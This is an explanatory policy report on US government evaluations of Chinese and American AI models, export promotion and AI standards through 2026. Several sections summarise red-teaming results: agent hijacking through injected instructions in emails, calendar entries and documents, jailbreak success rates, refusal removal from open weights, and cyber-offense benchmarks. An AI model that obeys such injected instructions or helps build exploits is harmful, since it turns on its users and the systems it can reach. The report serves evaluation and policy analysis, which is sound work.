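NIST stated that DeepSeek models echoed "four times as many" misleading party narratives as American ones. In Chinese, V3.1 repeated party talking points 12% of the time, compared with 2% or 3% for an American model. In English, V3.1's rate was 5%. With the jailbreak, R1-0528 complied 94% of the time. The summary presented both findings as multiples, but a buyer could reasonably dismiss the one about party narratives and refuse to deploy the model because of the one about jailbreaking.

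The rates also measure only how often attempted attacks succeed. At a 37% hijacking rate, about one in three attempts works, but the harm in practice depends on how often anyone tries. An agent that reads only a company's own files is at less risk than one that reads every email from outside.

How much jailbreaks matter depends on who the attacker is. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website has to expect customers to try them, so the 94% rate is a problem for the bank. A criminal who downloads the weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because anyone with a copy of an open-weight model, including gpt-oss, can remove its refusals entirely.

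### Scoring propaganda

To measure how much models agree with the party, the center asked them 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese. A model's score is the average share of relevant party talking points that its answers agree with. The center also tested American models as a baseline, which was not part of the action plan, and they scored 2–3%.

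The score is open to question because someone had to decide which of the party's positions count as "inaccurate and misleading", NIST's description of the narratives. That is easy for a false claim about a documented event but much harder for a claim about a disputed border. The score may also miss censorship when a model declines to answer, since it might not repeat any talking point.

The center used a larger set of questions for Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025 and warned that the scores were not comparable with those in the DeepSeek report. In Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points, roughly the same as for R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model the center had tested. In English the figure was 7%, and the center found little censorship in Spanish or Arabic.

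This pattern matters for the argument that Chinese models carry the party's message abroad. A user in Mexico or Egypt would have seen little of that message, at least on these questions, but Chinese speakers outside China had more reason for concern.

Kimi K2 Thinking was the last Chinese model for which the center published a propaganda score. The center's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 in May 2026 and of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July did not include one. In August, Representative Ro Khanna complained to Lutnick about the center's "refusal to publish findings on PRC AI content manipulation" and asked whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He pointed out that the action plan had explicitly called for these evaluations, though under the plan they were to be published only "as appropriate".

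Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the White House ordered the center in June 2026 to pause its public reports. That order came too late to explain the omission in May. The V4 evaluation also left out hijacking and jailbreaks, so the center may simply have run fewer tests.

### What officials concluded and critics disputed

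Lutnick said DeepSeek's weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The center had tested only three models, all from DeepSeek, so its results don't apply to French or Japanese AI, or to other Chinese developers. One of those Chinese developers did much better on security in 2026.

In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the center keep publishing. He wrote that its research on DeepSeek's open-source models helped businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Budd (2026)). This fairly describes the purpose of such research, but it refers to platforms rather than models. Platforms also store users' data, and the center's tests had not covered where that data is kept.

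Hartford's main complaint in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* is that NIST's report blurs the difference between using DeepSeek's own app, which sends prompts to China, and running the weights at home or with a trusted host, which doesn't. Hartford, who develops open models, including some with the refusals removed, called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". In his view, NIST counted downloads of the weights as adoption while warning of national security risks that apply to the app.

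Hartford is right that the report contains no evidence of backdoors or spying, even though Lutnick had told the center to look for them in his June 2025 task list. The hijacking results show that outsiders can subvert DeepSeek's models, but not that DeepSeek wants them to. Hartford proposes running the model at home and watching the network traffic, but this proves less than he thinks, because a model that only answers questions sends nothing by itself. Once it has an email account and a web browser, as it did in the center's tests, it can send out whatever an attacker asks for.

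His other objections vary in strength:

- **Comparison models.** Hartford asked why the center had left out American and European open models such as Llama and Mistral, suspecting that weak safeguards are common to open models. The center did include gpt-oss, but the averages in NIST's summary don't separate it from the closed models. MeriTalk noted that xAI's Grok, which had produced misinformation and hateful language, was also missing.
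- **One-sided bias tests.** The center tested American models for Chinese propaganda but didn't test any model for American bias. This is true, and it limits the result to one kind of slant.
- **Secret benchmarks.** Outsiders cannot reproduce a private test. The evaluation of V4 shows why the center wants some anyway, because V4 did much better on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report.
- **Cost.** Hartford said DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token" and that NIST gave no method. The center had compared the cost of completed tasks, and it explained how it chose the pair.

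Hartford blamed DeepSeek's weak safeguards on its smaller spending on safety training. That explanation is plausible, and it would mean the safeguards can be fixed. He also advised developers to put a separate guard model around any model they deploy. The center's published figures don't show how DeepSeek's models would have performed with a guard model.

NIST's claims about adoption are harder to interpret. It reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but R1 came out that month, so the starting point was low. In December the center wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking had received 10% as many downloads in its first month as R1, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, so gpt-oss had more than twice R1's first-month downloads. But on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' queries to many models, DeepSeek's V3.1 received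 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks, about 25% more than gpt-oss.

### Measuring the gap in months

The center concluded that V4, DeepSeek's best model, trailed the American frontier by about eight months. On the center's tests, V4 performed like GPT-5, which was released about eight months before it. DeepSeek's own tests put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

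The center worked this out with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

The center finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the table, scored 1,260. On a task where V4 has a 50% chance of success, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

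The method works well when benchmarks are added and retired, since a new model doesn't have to be run on every old test. Its weakness is that it gives each model a single ability score, and V4 was much stronger in some subjects than in others. In mathematics, V4 scored 96% or 97% on all three tests, ahead of Opus 4.6 each time. On PortBench, the center's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

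The estimated delay therefore depends on the mix of subjects. The center gave five subjects equal weight, and V4's score in abstract reasoning came from a single benchmark, on which it scored 46% against 79% for GPT-5.5. That one test counted for as much as the three mathematics tests together. Someone who cares mostly about mathematics would put the delay at much less than eight months, and someone who wants an agent to write software might put it higher.

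The center said it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which would rule out picking the unflattering ones afterwards. It also checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's reported scores. The eight-month figure is a careful estimate, but it doesn't explain the delay. Export controls on chips could produce a gap of that size, and so could routinely copying American models after their release.

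### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In July 2026 the center returned to Chinese models with fuller security tests. On 17 July, about five weeks after the reported pause, it published its findings on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026). It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when released in June.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that the model's overall ability matches that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. The lag appears shorter than V4's, but part of the change may come from the tests, because CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning, on which V4 was weak. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. Britain's AI Security Institute, using its own tests, estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025 (UK AISI).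 The agreement between the two sets of tests makes it more believable that the cyber gap is shrinking.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two private companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. The center found it well behind. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and tests whether it can build a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. These findings can both be true because spotting a flaw is easier than turning it into an attack.

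The hijacking test had also become more demanding since 2025. The center tried 31 published attacks on each model in a trial round, then used the most effective one in the scored round, as a real attacker would. The attacks arrived in emails, calendar entries or documents. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system generated new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones.

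This result makes it hard to treat weak security as a general trait of Chinese or open models. DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack in 2025, but less than a year later a different company's model was much harder to hijack.

GLM-5.2 did worse on misuse. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build a working exploit but stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did.

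The center tested the American models' capability with the filters that developers add around them switched off, to see the most the models could do. It tested hijacking and misuse with the filters on, as the public gets them. Each choice makes sense, but the combined results don't describe any American product that people can buy, because the full hacking ability comes from one version and the safeguards from the other. The Chinese models had no added filters in either case. The center warned that testing them through their developers' own services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

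The joint British and American test of Kimi K3, published on 23 July, covered only cybersecurity. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders and had been given a deliberate way in, so success shows that a model can attack small, poorly protected systems (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

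K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, which the best models achieved on about half of the 41 tasks. The assessment lists GLM-5.2's score on the benchmark as 24%, although the center had published 21.4% six days before. The difference is small but larger than the 0.9-point error the center had reported, so small changes in how testers run a model can evidently affect its score more than chance does.

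The action plan had justified testing American models partly as a way to learn what capabilities adversaries would soon have. The government's 2026 measurements put that advance notice at four to eight months, which is enough time to repair known flaws in important software but not to write an international standard.

### From a test to a standard

Lutnick linked the DeepSeek report to standards, saying his department would keep the American lead partly by "setting the standards". But the report's verdict could never become a standard, because a committee such as SC 42 has no procedure for declaring one company's model worse than another's. Its findings about V3.1 were also of little use once DeepSeek released V4.

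The test methods could gain wider acceptance abroad. A standard for hijacking tests might require a tester to try a set number of attacks, choose the strongest in a trial round, and report the success rate with its margin of error and the safeguards in place. A Chinese company could run that test, and China's delegates could vote for it without conceding anything about DeepSeek. Delegates from other countries would also find it easier to support a method if they had not first learned of it from a press release about American dominance.

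Some of this work is under way. NIST lists guidance on the statistics of AI evaluations and a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. It also lists an agreement to support the evaluation of AI during federal procurement, which could give the center's methods practical force without a committee vote.

Other governments are testing the same models. NIST's list includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, and Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of the model in October. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reported that the institute found the model more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor. If several countries measure exploit development in similar ways, the method may become a de facto standard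 before any committee considers it.

PortBench and the hijacking test work partly because they are private, so developers cannot train their models on the questions. But a foreign laboratory cannot adopt a test it has never seen. School examination boards deal with this by publishing the syllabus and marking rules while keeping each year's questions secret until the exam. An AI standard could do the same, provided that other countries trusted whoever wrote the questions.

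## July 2025 to 2026: promoting American technology as the standard

On 23 July 2025, the day the AI Action Plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). He wanted "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models" to be "adopted worldwide". The government would help groups of American companies sell foreign buyers a complete AI system, from chips to applications, and the standards would spread with the sales. The order assigns no work in any standards committee.

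### How sales can set a standard

Suppose a health ministry moves its patient records to an American cloud and builds a triage assistant on an American model. Its programmers write software for that cloud's databases and that model's interface, and its security staff plan audits around the provider's access logs. When the ministry buys its next system, it will probably ask for one that works with the existing one. A supplier with an incompatible system would then have to adapt it or lose the tender, even though no standards committee had voted on the requirement.

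Nvidia has benefited for years from having its technology treated as the standard. It released CUDA, its software for programming its chips, in 2007, and researchers later built much of modern AI on it. Anyone who buys a rival's chip may have to rewrite or at least retest code that already works, so the rival's chip has to be much cheaper or faster to justify switching.

Compatibility can spread a standard even faster. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect a model to outside tools and data. Its competitors OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol the following spring because a tool built once would then work with all three companies' models.

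An interface can spread without the product it came from, which is a problem for Washington. DeepSeek designed its online service to accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a developer can move a simple application from OpenAI to DeepSeek by changing the web address, key and model name. OpenAI's format has become a de facto standard, which in this case makes it easier for developers to leave OpenAI. Lock-in is therefore much stronger for chips and clouds than for models.

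American technology sales influence other countries' policies even less reliably. An American model sold in Germany still has to comply with the EU's AI Act, and a government whose ministries use American cloud services can vote for a Chinese draft standard in SC 42. Careful buyers will also insist on a second supplier to avoid lock-in.

### What an export package contains

Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program within 90 days. The call for proposals opened on 1 April 2026, more than eight months after the order. William Kimmitt, the Commerce official in charge of trade promotion, said the programme would help ensure that the next generation of AI infrastructure "is built on American technology, standards, and values", according to the International Trade Administration, the department's export agency.

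The detailed rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team of companies that offers a full-stack export package without a particular buyer in mind. It can have any number of members and any legal form, but an American company with experience abroad must lead it as the "anchor member". An American subsidiary of a foreign group does not qualify. The package must cover five layers, and the largest supplier by value in each layer must belong to the consortium.

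| Layer | Examples | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, cloud services, networking | Normally at least 51% US content by value |
| Data | Pipelines and labelling systems | No suppliers controlled from a "country of concern" |
| Models | Language models and other AI systems | Owner at least 51% American; special rule for open-weight models |
| Security | Protection of models and systems | As for data, plus a description of the standards met |
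| Applications | Software for schools, hospitals, farms or banks | As for data |

"Countries of concern" is a legal category that includes China. An open-weight model with a foreign owner can still qualify if an American company deploys, secures and supports it. A consortium could therefore presumably offer a French open-weight model on an American cloud, but it could not offer a Chinese one even under those conditions. The ban applies to models "developed by" Chinese entities, so it is unclear whether it covers a Chinese model that an American company has trained further.

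In exceptional cases, the department also lets a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" supply most of the hardware, or the model, in a package for its own country. This is a sensible concession to governments that want a domestic company involved, but it weakens the mechanism, because a country that supplies its own model keeps control of the layer its developers see most.

The programme's standards requirement is in the security layer, where applicants have to describe the American cybersecurity standards their package would meet, "or comparable frameworks appropriate to the target market". The department names two NIST documents: the Cybersecurity Framework, which Lutnick seems to have had in mind at his confirmation hearing, and a publication that lists baseline security controls for information systems. Both deal with information security in general, so a buyer could get a package that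 follows NIST's advice on passwords and backups without adopting any American method for testing an AI model.

### What support a package gets

American diplomats and trade officials present the selected packages to foreign governments and companies. The consortium may also get faster review of its export licences and referrals to federal lenders. In the executive order, Trump listed loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies as the available tools. The State Department leads a group of agencies that coordinates them. The department also has to write a strategy for promoting American AI technologies "and standards", and to look for technical barriers to trade, such as foreign regulations that American products cannot meet.

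The department warned applicants that selection does not guarantee a licence, financing or government advocacy for a particular consortium. Other American companies can still ask for help outside the programme.

Under an additional condition described in the AI Action Plan, agencies were to help with deals that "meet U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", as quoted in *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the Washington think tank IAPS. If agencies enforced that condition on each loan, it would work much like domestic procurement. Under the April call, applicants are asked to describe their security measures, and their answers are weighed against other considerations without a fixed score.

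### The first 33 packages

Companies submitted 78 applications before the window closed on 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). The Commerce Department had said it aimed to check each one within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days, so even the last applicants could have expected an answer by late September. It named the first 33 packages on 16 November. By then the programme had become the American SI Exports Program, after Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence".

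Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). Salesforce is another, and *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes its package. It combines the company's own cloud architecture, data-governance software from Informatica, a choice of models from Salesforce or other developers, and a platform on which customers build AI agents. A tax office that spent two years writing its procedures into the agent platform could change the model fairly easily but would find it much harder to leave Salesforce.

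Buyers are not obliged to purchase a package that has been selected. By late November the government had approved a list of sellers, with no contracts attached. A second phase opened on 30 November for "on-demand" applications, in which companies can seek support for a single deal without offering all five layers. This will probably produce sales sooner, because few buyers need everything at once, but it gives up part of the original plan to sell the layers together so that they would reinforce each other.

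Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, had warned in June that the programme could become a vehicle for approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. They wanted the administration to treat it as economic statecraft. The right test is whether the programme produces deals that would not otherwise have happened. If Microsoft would have sold the same cloud contract without a diplomat's help, the programme has not changed whose technology the buyer uses.

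The department seems to have recognized the problem. In the April call, it said a proposal would generally have a stronger case where American officials could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. But this was a preference, and the department also promised to select every proposal it found to be in the national interest, with no limit on the number. A list of 33 packages from 19 lead companies doesn't suggest that it focused on a few contested markets.

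### Chip deals and chip controls

The largest transfers of American AI hardware have come through separate agreements between governments. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to authorize the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The buyers must control physical and remote access to the chips and verify who their customers are, and the department's export-control bureau will monitor them.

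Those conditions are probably the most effective standard-setting in the effort. A data centre in Doha has to follow American security rules or lose its chips, and no committee had to agree to those rules. But if a buyer can get chips of similar quality elsewhere, Washington loses its power to set the terms.

The same scarcity limits how far American technology can spread. A rule that took effect on 19 November, three days after the department named its 33 packages, requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that chips will be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)). An American cloud provider that meets them can therefore equip a data centre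 in Brazil without a licence, while a Brazilian company must apply for one.

That helps make American clouds the standard, but a Brazilian official may see it as a reason to avoid depending on them. The bureau also threatened countries that tolerate evasion of the rule with import restrictions or other consequences. This makes American supply look less dependable to the buyers to whom American diplomats are now offering a range of options.

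### Agreements with allies

Between September and October 2025 the administration signed "technology prosperity deals" with Britain, Japan and South Korea. All three cover exports and standards, and give a new description of what the national AI institutes should do together. None is legally binding, and the two Asian deals are very similar to the British one, as McKenzie (2025) reported for the American Institute of Physics.

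The two governments signed the British memorandum on 18 September. They intend to promote "U.S. and UK AI exports" across the full stack. The American center and Britain's AI Security Institute are to work towards "best practices in metrology and standards development for AI models" (White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*). Metrology is the science of measurement. The two bodies are also to study the most advanced models and exchange staff, much as they had since 2024.

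The Japanese text goes further on standards. The two countries plan to promote exports of their infrastructure, hardware, models, software and applications "and related standards", according to the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025). This matches the Trump administration's theory, except that the standards would be Japanese as well as American. The two countries also want to harmonize their guidelines where they can, which would be unnecessary if Japan simply meant to adopt the American ones.

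The memorandum calls for "refocusing" the partnership between the American center and Japan's AI Safety Institute, with the stated mission of promoting innovation by "fostering a secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem". The Biden administration had often used "trustworthy" to describe the AI it wanted. The White House's summary, *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), left the word out and described the new focus as "metrology and standards innovation". With this difference in wording, each government could tell its public that the institutes were doing what it preferred.

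The agreement with South Korea covers exports across the stack, joint work by the institutes on measurement and standards, and "safety standards", according to Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space*. The White House instead emphasized the agreement's plans to reduce burdens on technology companies and remove barriers to new ways of hosting data. Asia Business Daily (2026) reported that the two governments agreed in February 2026 to set up a working group to carry out the deal.

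Britain's deal ran into trouble because it was tied to trade, taking effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate economic agreement. Washington suspended it in December 2025. Talks restarted in February, but *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that in October the two sides were still stuck on Britain's digital services tax and its online safety rules. The two countries' institutes worked together without waiting for a settlement, testing Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their cooperation seems more durable than the deal that was supposed to support it because each institute has something the other wants.

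A wider group has formed around Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on the supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. It grew to 24 signatories in June 2026, when the European Union, Germany and eight others joined, according to Britain News' *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama* (2026). Nearly three dozen economies also signed a statement endorsing "pro-innovation" AI regulation. Singapore signed Pax Silica, and five months later it was on the list of countries that need licences for advanced chips.

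The project in Panama could matter more for standards than the statement. The State Department plans to fund a system that records where chips and other AI goods came from, so that vetted shipments clear customs faster. If it works, the department wants to extend it to other members. An exporter in Chile or Greece would then have to keep its records in that system's format to get the faster clearance.

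### Agents, zero drafts and shared testing tools

Neither of the NIST documents in the export programme was written for AI agents, which many of these companies now most want to sell. In February 2026 the center at NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to fill the gap. Its three lines of work are helping industry write standards and take them to international bodies, supporting open protocols that let agents work together, and researching agents' security and identity.

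A standard would help with identity, for example. If a traveller's agent books a room from a hotel's agent, the hotel needs to know whose agent it is, what it may spend, and who pays if it makes a mistake. Login systems are mostly designed for a person with a password or a program that does one predictable thing. That month, NIST published a concept paper on how to identify agents, limit their authority and record what they do. The center had asked the public in January about threats to agents, including the hijacking attacks it had used against DeepSeek's models.

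These early products contain questions and no requirements. The companies were well ahead on protocols, since Anthropic's had been in wide use for about a year. NIST's best course may be to help turn this de facto standard into a formal one, as ISO did with PDF. Chinese companies also support the protocol, so SC 42 might even approve such a proposal with little opposition.

NIST had started a second project, the "zero drafts" pilot, in March 2025. Standards committees normally take months or years to produce a first text. In the pilot, NIST collects views from anyone interested, writes a preliminary draft and hands it to a standards body, whose members can change it however they like. During 2025, NIST published outlines for two proposed standards, one on documenting datasets and models and the other on testing AI systems.

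An outline is a modest result, but zero drafts suit how committees work, because the country that brings a decent text to the first meeting decides what everyone else has to amend. They also let small companies comment without paying to send an engineer to a week of meetings abroad. However, a zero draft has no guaranteed votes, and in SC 42 it would face the same ballots as any other proposal.

In July 2026 NIST also opened a platform for AI evaluations. Shared software can spread a test method faster than a document can, because people who run the same code measure things the same way even if they haven't read the standard. Britain's institute showed this when it released its testing software, Inspect, for free in 2024. Evaluators in other countries adopted it because it saved them work. NIST's platform will have to compete with Inspect on how much work it saves evaluators.

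### Free Chinese models

An American export package needs a consortium, a buyer with a large budget and probably an export licence, while a software company in Nairobi can download a Chinese model for free. The White House argued that adoption creates standards when it called open-weight models possible "global standards". If that is right, widespread use could make Alibaba's Qwen a standard just as it could an American model.

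Adoption of Chinese open-weight models has been substantial. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that, over the most recent year in its data, Chinese developers' models received about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, while American companies' models received about 16%. *State of AI* (2025), by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, measured actual use on OpenRouter's service. Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic there rose from just over 1% in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, averaging about 13% over the year.

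Download counts are an imperfect measure of use, because one automated system can download the same model thousands of times and nobody tracks what people do with their copies. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models and switch between them, while a bank with a contract for OpenAI's models usually buys them directly and so doesn't appear in the data. The two figures are good evidence that many developers choose Chinese models when switching is easy, but they provide little evidence about hospitals and ministries, the export programme's target customers.

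Some public bodies have made the same choice, though. AI Singapore, a national research programme, builds models for Southeast Asian languages. It based earlier versions on models from Meta and Google, but in late 2025 it released one based on Qwen. Everyone who builds on that version inherits Qwen's way of dividing text into tokens and its strengths and gaps in each language, probably without thinking of the model as Chinese technology.

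How much influence this gives China is debatable. A company can run Qwen on Nvidia chips in an American data centre, reach it through OpenAI's request format, and replace it a year later. Microsoft and Amazon both offer DeepSeek's models on their clouds. Then American companies keep most of the revenue and the layers that are hardest to replace, while the Chinese developer gains a reputation and some free testing from users. A customer that has fine-tuned the model must repeat the training and checks to replace it, but that is still less work than moving to another cloud.

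Washington has responded in several ways. The NIST center's tests gave buyers reasons to worry about DeepSeek's security, though its later results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, to build fully open American models for scientists. The sum is useful for a research laboratory but tiny next to what the leading companies spend. The same month, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in more than five years.

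The November chip rule restricts chips for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, so that those companies cannot train new models abroad on chips they may not buy at home. This could slow development of the next Qwen model, but people can still run the copies of existing models they have already downloaded.

The ban on Chinese models in export packages is the response most likely to backfire. A buyer who wants to run a Chinese model on American chips gets no help from the programme, and may find a Chinese cloud company willing to supply the whole system. The United States could then lose the chip and cloud sales, where its hold on customers is strongest, by excluding Chinese models, even though the model is the easiest layer to swap. The ban does make sense if the aim is to reduce dependence on Chinese technology, and it would be odd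 for American diplomats to promote DeepSeek.

Chinese AI developers have a reason to encourage downloads of their free models. When DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, it said the model used a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. If popular free models come to run best on Chinese hardware, companies whose developers use those models could eventually buy Chinese chips to run them.

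## April to December 2026: the center tests American frontier models under White House control

In 2025 the Trump administration had mostly described dangerous AI as something adversaries might build or steal. That description became harder to maintain on 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Over the next eight months the government signed up more American developers for testing before release. It also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested the models, to stop publishing its assessments, and gave other agencies much of the authority over the most capable models.

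### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public at first. It gave the model to selected companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, for defensive security work under an initiative called Project Glasswing, according to UPI (2026). The restriction was meant to give engineers time to find and fix holes in their software before criminals could use the same model to find and exploit them.

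Britain's AI Security Institute measured the model's improvement over earlier ones in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that the British and American testers later ran on Kimi K3. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and reached step 22 on average, while the next-best model, Anthropic's own Opus 4.6, reached step 16.

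UK AISI counted Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since it began testing. It also described the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, because nobody can recall an open-weight model or keep its safeguards in place. That time was short, as Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on the same simulated network in July, slightly more than Opus 4.6 had.

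The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had built the model. Earlier in the year, the administration had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", Gizmodo reported. Officials now needed Anthropic's cooperation to find out what its newest models could do.

### New agreements and a vacant director's post

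The center had trouble keeping a director. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and dropped him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (The Daily Signal, 2026) reported the department's account that Burns was still going through onboarding when it decided on someone else. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.

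The two accounts are compatible, since the department gave no reason. The reported objection was only to Anthropic, although Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and a tester has a conflict of interest when he tests models from any company he came from. Most people who have tested frontier models learned to do so at one of a few companies, so the center will struggle to find an experienced director if a past job at a disfavored company rules a candidate out.

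His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. On 5 May, under Fall, the center announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. The three companies agreed to supply versions of their models with few or no safeguards. Safeguards can make a model refuse to discuss cyberattacks, which makes it hard to test whether the model can plan one.

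The center said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report by Garance Burke carried by ABC News, put the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Congress had allowed the old institute up to the same amount in 2024, when it had agreements with two companies instead of five and nobody had asked it to assess Chinese models.

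Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months as director. Quartz (2026) reported that officials gave no reason. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, although in April the department had announced Fall as "the next Director". Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, became the center's acting head. Bennet (2026) reported that the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by 8 November.

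Raman ran an agency of several thousand people while also serving as the center's acting director. During his time leading the center, other parts of the government were deciding who would control frontier testing.

### The June executive order

On 2 June, Trump signed an order on government access to new models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He had postponed the signing, and an earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model before its wider release, according to Gizmodo. The final order allows up to 30 days.

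The order creates a category called the "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold for the category. The director of the NSA decides which models are above that threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

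The same agencies were to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access, and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of power grids and banks, that would get the model early to strengthen their defences. The order places the 30-day period before the developer gives the model to these partners, although news reports usually described it as a period before general release. The public could therefore wait much longer than 30 days.

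The NSA has more experience with cyberattacks than NIST and can use secret knowledge of real vulnerabilities in its tests. But the order left the center with a minor part in work it was already doing. The order names NIST's director only as one of the officials the lead agencies must consult, and the NSA does not have to consult the director before designating a model. A year earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had described the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government.

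| | The center's agreements | Framework under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | NIST's center | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Subjects | Capabilities and risks, including biology | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Access | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Results | The center published some | Classified, and shared "as appropriate" |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

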